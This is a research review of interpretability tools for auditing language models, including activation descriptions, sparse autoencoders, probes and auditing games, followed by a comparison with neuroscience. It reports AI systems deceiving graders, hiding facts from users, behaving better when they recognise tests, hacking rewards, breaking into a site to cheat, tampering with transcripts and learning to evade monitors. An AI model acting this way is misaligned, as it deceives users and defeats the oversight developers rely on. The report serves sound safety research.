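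How much an NLA helped also depended on which training data the agent could search. It raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data. Agents that could search only the first-stage text did better than agents that could search everything, and an NLA did not help them further. The agents tended to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they looked there first when they could. With only the first-stage text, they searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

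The researchers used some knowledge of the answer to set up the test. They trained the NLA at a layer just before the midpoint of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often described particular biases but did not mention reward models. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose.

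The win also doesn't establish that the target's knowledge of the Oxford documents caused its use of chocolate. The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained the same knowledge. Given an activation about chocolate, it might have described the paper from its own weights, whether or not the target was using that knowledge at the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept part of this, since they interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge that was latent in the target. The verbalizer's own knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, because an NLA at the later layer should have had it too. An auditor may not care about the difference, because the incriminating knowledge is in the target's weights either way.

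*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoided this problem with a simpler test. It used twelve models that had each learned to conceal a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and verbalizers made for the original models, which had not learned the word. The word still appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. The three models made from each original read the same user message, so rewording that message could not reveal which word was the secret. A single word is much easier to put into a description than a motive.

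The win rate in the rerun also depends on how Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. The researchers thought the 2025 rubric gave too little credit to auditors who found the evidence in activations rather than in training data, so they added a clause to correct this. They then tuned the rubric until it agreed with two authors' grades on 22 reports. The clause seems fair, and it also applied to agents with SAEs. But the auditor, its software and the rubric had all changed since 2025, so the 12% to 15% can't be compared with the earlier 13%.

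### Detecting harmful requests

A known answer can also be a label on a piece of text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests from users. They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on another 3,850 prompts from different datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat it in capital letters.

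An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

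Smith and colleagues had expected a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features to do better on new prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. To test whether it did worse because the SAE was losing information, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower when the SAE had received the extra training. The reconstructions were therefore missing some of what the model represents about harmful intent.

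SAEs were useful for finding errors in the data. One of the best features for separating the two sets of training prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this difference and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe too. The comparison may therefore be a little unfair to SAEs, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods can catch such errors about as well. It also found that SAEs beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

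Smith and colleagues, however, cite work at Anthropic in which SAE features had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology when the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Goodfire argues that most of these evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they used well-labelled data and test examples similar to the training examples. The point about labels is reasonable, but the DeepMind team deliberately made its test prompts different from the training examples.

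Marks raised the more basic objection that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better classifier, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability unless someone examines the direction it has learned, so he would take the result as a sign that this task doesn't need interpretability. A DeepMind researcher replied that people do want to detect harmful intent, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. Both points seem right. The result is evidence against using SAEs as monitors, but it doesn't settle whether they help someone who has no labels and doesn't know what to look for. DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment.

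### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* tests the case without labels. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or hard-coding the answers to programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models. This second step was necessary because, before it, models trained on documents confessed on about half of the test prompts.

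An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
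| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Tools that do use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

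Some tools did better on particular models than on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 when it also had SAE features about AI governance to guide its questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with either of two text-only tools.

Some failures came from the agent rather than the tools. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE found features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A better auditor might get more from the same tools, so the ranking depends on this agent as much as on the methods. Text-only methods also have limits. Sheshadri and colleagues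 cite a 2025 game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### When the model explains itself

A tool can also appear to work because the agent would have got the answer by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten fields, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and decide whether to break a safety policy based on only one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false one, and the rest learned no explanation.

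Suppose an agent has example decisions D, the model's explanation V and a new case X, and wants to predict the decision Y. If a tool adds the output W, the best possible accuracy can rise by at most

gain ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the information W provides about Y beyond what the agent already has. If the explanation reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

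In the experiment, the agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool for the same ten cases, then predicted the model's other decisions:

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
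| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a gradient-based method, meaning that it uses gradients to estimate how much each field affects the decision. Only gradient-based methods helped consistently. Zhong and colleagues also measured what the tools' scores depend on. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but 2% of the variation in logit-lens scores. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in logit-lens scores, so those scores mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt and not which ones mattered.

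A program that didn't use the model's internals was competitive even with the best tool. It took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%. The program had an advantage because it was designed for a rule known to be a tree, and no auditor would know that about a real model. The poor result for circuit tracing also needs careful interpretation, because the agent received a finished readout and couldn't run the interventions that provide the best evidence for an attribution graph.

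### How a flaw gets into a model

All these scores depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and made sure that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but some models were still easier to interpret than others.

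Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly. The figure fell to 16.3% when a different model learned the quirk only by imitating one of these models. It was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident than adding it afterwards. The ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk, and mixing in unrelated data, which people had expected to hide a quirk, sometimes made it easier to find. The best results usually required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a new model may not have.

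These models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. Still, the study gives a concrete reason to think that success on planted flaws overstates success on natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains in auditing games carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

Most of these games also provide little evidence about false alarms. In *AuditBench* and the hidden-objective game, every target has a flaw, and the auditor knows this. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two innocent models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither innocent model. But the saboteurs had not been trained to avoid detection, and five models are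 too few to estimate how often such an audit would flag an innocent one.

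## What the methods have found in models in use

When auditors examine a model before its release, they don't know the right answer in advance, so they have to check a tool's results against other evidence. Several well-documented examples come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to read the model's activations.

### Russian replies to English prompts

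Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the user had mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached that word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. According to the descriptions, it had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker.

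The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The language of the reply came up well before the reply began and kept coming up, while other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the descriptions were not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

The model settled on a language so early, and on so little evidence, that the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. Someone might have translated the prompts of some foreign-language examples into English and left the responses as they were. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the original language of an English prompt. The researchers later found training data like this.

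This strongly supports the hypothesis, because the NLA's descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty data, and that data existed whether or not the NLA was right. To show that the data caused the behaviour, they would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the Russian replies stopped.

### The tool that returned 492

Automated tests before release showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The system prompt told the model to report results accurately and said that the user could not see the tool's output. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

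The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. They mentioned deception and something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to its own earlier result.

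The graph is good evidence that the model had computed the answer in advance, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to mention the other number. The conclusion that the model had no plan to deceive depends only on the NLA, whose earlier descriptions didn't mention such a plan. This absence is weaker evidence than a positive finding, because a description never captures everything in an activation.

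### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, the instructions prohibited macros. The model wrote a script that used them anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. The NLA descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and described the false line as a way to mislead it. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

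The example is worrying, but the false line looks suspicious even without the activations. The verbalizer, the part of an NLA that writes the descriptions, could therefore have drawn the same conclusion itself. The experiment on odd and even numbers showed that Opus 4.6 can act on a reward without mentioning it, but that experiment tested a different model in an artificial setting, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing when it wrote the script.

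### Recognising a test

Companies test whether a model will blackmail, sabotage or deceive, and rely on it to behave in the test as it would in use. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal representations of being tested and suppressed them by steering. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

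Opus 4.6 rarely said that it suspected a test. In one version of the blackmail scenario, it decided against blackmail and didn't question the situation in its written reasoning, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They used a grading model to classify whether each description referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Descriptions that mentioned only the format of a task, such as a chemistry exam question, were difficult to classify. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the grading model's on 97% of them.

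By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

The choice of 50 tokens has a large effect on these percentages. If a description wrongly refers to a test with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

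1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when p is 0.1% and about 39% when p is 1%. The researchers estimated the background rate from 50 transcripts of people at Anthropic using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and 2 were flagged (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it was reasonable for the descriptions to mention tests. But 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above the 5% line may not differ from ordinary use.

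Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to make it more or less suspicious:

| Change | Evaluations | Transcripts that the NLA measure counted as aware |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards "this is a test" | 6 | More on all six |
| Steering away from it | 6 | Fewer on all six |
| Steering away with increasing strength | 9 | Steadily fewer on three; near zero from the start on six |
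| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | 11 | The same or fewer on all eleven, with several differences within the noise |

The steering vectors came from the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't say this. For the last row, Claude rewrote the prompts, for example turning an exam question about identifying a compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab.

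These checks differ in how well they show whether the verbalizer adds its own inferences. A realistic prompt gives both the model and the verbalizer fewer clues, so the last row would look much the same whether or not the verbalizer was adding inferences. Steering towards a test puts the idea into the activations, and the NLA then reads it back. Steering away is the most informative check, because removing the model's own representation of a test should have made less difference if the verbalizer had been guessing from the exam format alone.

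The NLA measure also failed in the blackmail evaluation, where it was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. One reason is that the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to where the model stated it. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and they don't treat a score of 20% as a 20% chance that the model suspects a test.

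Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would be simpler, but the question may prompt it to put together clues it hadn't connected before, and a deceptive model could lie. The researchers accept that a linear probe might also work.

Awareness of being tested also matters less on some evaluations than on others. Nine of the 16 evaluations tested ability, and the descriptions sometimes named one of these, the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Recognising a familiar set of coding problems does not necessarily change how a model solves them. For the safety tests, the important question is what the model does once it no longer represents the situation as a test, which Anthropic had asked about Sonnet 4.5.

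### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

NLAs take too much computation to cover everything a model does, but a linear probe takes far less. If an activation has 10,000 numbers, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, and the model has already computed the activation. A second model with 10 billion active parameters would need roughly 10 billion multiplications per token. The podcast Latent Space gives low computation and speed as practical reasons to use Goodfire's probes.

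In September 2026, Goodfire published probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The study followed an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. Some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so a monitor that reads only transcripts could miss such behaviour.

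Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The rates are this high partly because Goodfire counts a wide range of behaviour as reward hacking, including copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising an evaluation. Most people would call copying the solution cheating, but models often recognise an evaluation and still do the task honestly. Anyone using the probes would want to know how well they distinguish these two behaviours.

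To find the signal, the researchers used simple artificial examples of code and took the difference between two averages:

v = (average activation when the code cheats) − (average activation when it doesn't)

A direction found this way could easily represent an accidental property of the examples. To find out what it represents, the team looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into street maps and back, which had cheated by hiding the information it needed as a faint signal in the image.

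Neither passage resembles the artificial code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure. This evidence doesn't show what weaker activations mean, and weak activations were also a problem for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that a model reading the chain of thought misses, and that they work well beyond their training data. Their usefulness in practice depends on how many of their alarms are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. If half of a million attempts are hacks, it raises 450,000 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones. If only one in a thousand is a hack, it raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. A probe that works well on benchmarks where hacking is common could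 therefore give reviewers mostly false alarms in ordinary use, if hacking is rare there.

The probes suit training runs better, because hacking is common there and a false alarm does little harm. Goodfire suggests pausing a run when a hack is in progress. It also suggests using the alarms to find the impossible tasks and broken environments that encourage models to cheat, and fixing them before training continues.

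### Training on the signal

Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations in order to reduce them, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The company used the probe to steer the model while it was running, and used the probe's score as part of the reward in further reinforcement learning.

Goodfire's report that hallucinations fell by half would be more informative if it were read with the number of claims the model made. A model that goes from 4 false claims out of 20 to 2 out of 10 has halved its false claims, but its error rate is still 20%. Someone also has to check the claims without using the probe, because training that rewards low probe scores tends to lower them whether or not the answers improve.

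Many safety researchers object to training a model against a monitor. If the model earns more reward when the monitor detects less, it can learn to avoid detection and keep the bad behaviour. Developers can then no longer rely on the monitor to detect that behaviour. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases of this with monitors that read text. Some models learned hacks too subtle for the judging model to detect, and others impersonated the judge.

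Goodfire's main defence is that it runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. For a linear probe w and a text y that the model in training has written, there are two possible scores:

score from the model in training = w · x(y)

score from the frozen copy = w · x₀(y)

Here x(y) and x₀(y) are the activations of the model in training and of the frozen copy as each processes the same text. Under the first score, the model can earn more reward by changing what it writes or by representing the same false statement differently. Under the second, only changing the text can raise the reward, because training never alters the frozen copy. This removes the most direct way for a model to learn to hide its internal states from the probe.

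The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here* that the frozen copy is an improvement but thinks Goodfire is still taking a dangerous risk. Under enough pressure, the model could learn to write texts that the frozen copy misjudges, for instance by phrasing false statements so that the copy doesn't register them as doubtful. He adds that the experiment probably didn't apply enough pressure to cause a serious problem.

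Goodfire says it checked whether the model learned to subvert the probe. According to Rosa Del Mar's *Probe Based Hallucination Reduction And Monitorability Constraints* (2026), the company did not see this happen in the range of training it explored. When it trained the model harder, the model became incoherent first. That is reassuring about this probe and this model, since incoherent text is easy to notice. A more capable model might learn to fool the probe while still writing well, and a company training one would have good reason to stop before the text became incoherent. Goodfire's Tom McGrath acknowledges that there is no consensus in favour of using interpretability to guide training.

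It would be safer to train on one signal and keep a second, made from different data, only as a check. The second signal could still fail if both depended on the same direction in the activations, but training would not have rewarded the model for lowering it.

Hu and colleagues propose another way round the problem, called GRAFT. When a monitor detects a hack during training, the method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete at the end, instead of penalising the model. The model therefore gains nothing by evading the monitor. In the experiments, deleting the parameters could also remove hacks that the monitor had missed, presumably because those parameters had come to encode cheating more generally. The results so far are limited to small models and simple monitors. The method doesn't seem to require a monitor that reads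 text, so an activation probe could probably be used instead.

### Monitors in production and access to OpenAI's models

Anthropic already runs monitors based on its interpretability work while people use its models. In his December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Lindsey says that tools that translate activations into text are forming the basis of these monitors. The team does not yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and this caution fits the results for Opus 4.6. The monitors can still help pick out conversations that deserve a closer look, as long as other safeguards don't depend on them.

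Nearly all the evidence about leading closed models comes from the companies that make them. A new agreement may change this a little. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to study alignment.

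Goodfire's role differs from an independent auditor's. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a passage simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement with Goodfire looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that the acquisition OpenAI had considered would have cost more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good otherwise.

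In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, but many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time.

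These limits probably matter less for Goodfire than for the others, because its methods depend mostly on access to activations and weights. But conversations with staff can still be important. The Russian replies were caused by Anthropic's training data, and someone analysing only the model's activations could have suspected this but not confirmed it.

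## How the methods compare with recording from a living brain

Anyone with a model's weights can record every number the model computes, repeat the run and change any step. Neuroscientists have never had that kind of access to a mouse's brain, let alone a person's. But they have spent decades trying to explain behaviour from the activity of large networks of neurons, and their experience suggests how much interpretability researchers can learn from good access to a model.

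### Recording and stimulating neurons

Most neurons communicate through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. To record spikes in a living animal, researchers push a thin electrode into the brain and measure the voltage next to the cells. A recording site usually picks up several neurons at once, so software uses each spike's shape and its size at neighbouring sites to work out which neuron produced it. Neuropixels probes, silicon needles with densely packed recording sites, make it easier to tell neurons apart. According to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes*, a single neuron's spikes often appear at more than a dozen sites.

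*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Each mouse turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and got water if it turned the right way. The team inserted probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas, and recorded 621,733 "units", many of which mixed the spikes of several neurons. Only 75,708 units passed the checks for single neurons, an average of 108 per insertion. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so the single neurons recorded across all 139 animals equal about 0.1% of the neurons in one brain.

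Newer probes record more neurons at the same time. A standard Neuropixels probe records from 384 sites at once. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) presents one that records from 1,536. With two of these probes in a mouse, the researchers recorded an average of 1,139 neurons per session, compared with 285 when they cut the data down to imitate standard probes. Even 1,139 is only about one in 60,000 of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

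Calcium imaging covers more neurons but records their timing less precisely. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises. They then film the brain through a window in the skull. The glow lasts much longer than a spike and shows roughly how active a neuron has been. Other proteins respond to voltage directly, but filming them is much harder. Capturing single spikes requires hundreds or thousands of images per second, whereas a few are enough for calcium. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* (2025) reports calcium recordings from over 14,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, but voltage recordings from only a little over 200.

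Other microscopes record similar numbers of neurons over wider areas. *Ultra-wide-field, deep, adaptive two-photon microscopy for multi-scale neuronal imaging* (2026) reports 10,026 neurons across both hemispheres of an awake mouse. Better engineering can't raise these figures indefinitely. *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* describes a technique that is already close to the physical limits set by how much light living tissue tolerates and how long a fluorescent molecule takes to emit light. Recordings can cover a far larger share of the neurons in tiny animals. *Neural Coding for Effective Rehabilitation* cites recordings of more than 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish.

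The equipment also restricts what the animal can do. Most large microscopes are far bigger than a mouse, so researchers have to hold the animal's head still. *CortexCAM* notes that this prevents natural navigation and much else. Zong, Obenhaus and colleagues built a microscope that weighs less than 3 grams and records over 1,000 neurons while the mouse runs around (*Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice*, 2022). In people, researchers mostly use methods such as fMRI, which follows changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain but can't resolve single cells.

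To test whether neurons cause an effect, researchers stimulate or silence them. A current through an electrode activates whatever cells and fibres are nearby. Optogenetics is more selective because researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to make those neurons fire or stop them from firing. *Three-dimensional multi-site random access photostimulation (3D-MAP)* combines optogenetics with imaging. The researchers located neurons in a block of living mouse brain, stimulated all of them with flashes of light and recorded their calcium responses at the same time.

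### Access to a brain and to a model

The table assumes a researcher who has the model's weights.

| | Mouse brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 1,000 neurons with spike timing, or 10,000 or more with calcium imaging | Every activation |
| Noise | Neurons respond differently to identical stimuli, and sensors add errors | Almost none, apart from rounding |
| Exact repetition | Impossible | The same text gives practically the same activations |
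| Intervention | Stimulating or silencing some cells, often with side effects | Setting any activation to any value |
| Wiring | No complete map, though a roundworm and a fruit fly have one | Every weight |
| Change during the experiment | Learning, tiredness, thirst | The weights stay fixed |
| Training history | Evolution and a lifetime of mostly unrecorded experience | The developer can keep the data, but often doesn't publish it |

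Noise and repetition matter more than they may seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires four times on average when a mouse sees a certain image, with a standard deviation of two. If a researcher shows the image n times, the standard error of the average is

σ / √n

With one trial, the error is 2, too large to distinguish this image from one that makes the neuron fire five times. With 100 trials, it is 0.2. But the mouse isn't in the same state on the hundredth trial as on the first. In the brain-wide survey, sessions averaged 645 trials, and the mice became slower and less accurate towards the end. Over longer periods, the set of neurons that respond to a given stimulus can also change, which is called representational drift. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) studies this over a large area of cortex. A researcher needs to run a sentence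 through a language model only once to find out how the model represents it.

Neuroscientists also have to combine partial recordings from different animals. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* tries to infer the activity of unrecorded brain areas in one mouse from recordings of those areas in other mice. It uses 20 sessions from the brain-wide survey, each covering three to seven of eight chosen areas. To check the method, the researchers hide one recorded area per session and try to predict its activity. Interpretability researchers don't have this problem, though they may have to choose which activations to store. A hypothetical model of realistic size, with 60 layers and 10,000 numbers in each residual-stream vector, produces 600,000 numbers per token. At two bytes each, the numbers for a 100,000-token transcript take up 120 gigabytes, not counting the MLP neurons.

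Being able to search a model's training data is an underrated advantage over studying a living brain. Anthropic could confirm its explanation of why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian by searching the training data for badly translated examples. Neuroscientists can't look up the experiences that gave a mouse a particular habit. The laboratories in the brain-wide survey knew how they had taught the mice to turn the wheel, but not everything else that had shaped the animals' behavior.

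### Methods with a counterpart

A probe is nearly the same thing as a neural decoder. To decode a mouse's movements, researchers count each neuron's spikes over a short period and fit a weighted sum of the counts, just as a linear probe uses a weighted sum of activations. Chang and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout as it moved through seven positions, and could decode variables such as the angle of the tongue from most of the brain regions they recorded. Decoding improved as they recorded more neurons.

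Decoders share the main weakness of probes, which is that they can find information the system doesn't use. Meshulam and colleagues found activity related to an upcoming movement almost everywhere in the mouse brain, and it seems unlikely that all of it helps to cause the movement. They also cite studies in which researchers silenced regions that seemed to be involved in a decision, with little effect on behaviour. A failure to decode information is weaker evidence of its absence in a mouse than in a language model, because the information may be in neurons that nobody recorded. A probe takes in the whole activation, so if a well-trained linear probe fails on enough data, that activation probably doesn't contain the information in linear form.

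Ablation corresponds to a lesion, which destroys or silences part of a brain. In both cases, other parts can take over and hide how important the missing part was. But a damaged brain can reorganise over days or months, whereas a model's weights don't change after an ablation, so only components that already existed can compensate. Ablation can be more selective, because it can remove a single direction from an activation, while a lesion removes whole cells and everything else they do.

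Steering a model corresponds to stimulating a brain, and both can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Steering adds an exact vector, but a researcher who uses a flash of light to make neurons fire can't precisely control how strongly each one responds. Activation patching has no real counterpart in the brain, because that would require recording the full state of a region at one moment and recreating it during a different thought.

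A model's weights correspond to a connectome, a map of all the connections in a brain. The weights are more informative, because they include the exact strength of every connection and researchers know the function each unit applies. A connectome made from microscope images mostly shows which neurons connect, and leaves much unknown about how each neuron responds to its inputs. But the weights don't show how much one position in a text will influence another, because the model recalculates its attention shares for every prompt.

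### Recording everything in a games console

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the methods of neuroscience could explain a system to which researchers had complete access. They chose the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's circuits and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This wiring map, or connectome, was accurate enough to simulate the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording recorded the activity of every transistor and analysed the data as if it came from a brain.

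Jonas and Kording could judge the results because engineers know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with parts such as registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which add them. The researchers wanted to see whether the standard methods would lead to this description.

They began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still reached its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference, and 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

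Other methods gave results that were just as easy to over-interpret. Some transistors appeared to be tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present was directly related to that brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were only by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, another part that holds numbers, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

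The last analysis used all the transistors at once and reduced their activity to six components. One component followed the chip's clock, and another the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers or carries out an instruction. Chang and colleagues, whose probes appeared nine years later, still use Granger causality to find links between neurons. Their larger recordings revealed many more links, but recording more neurons doesn't show what a link means.

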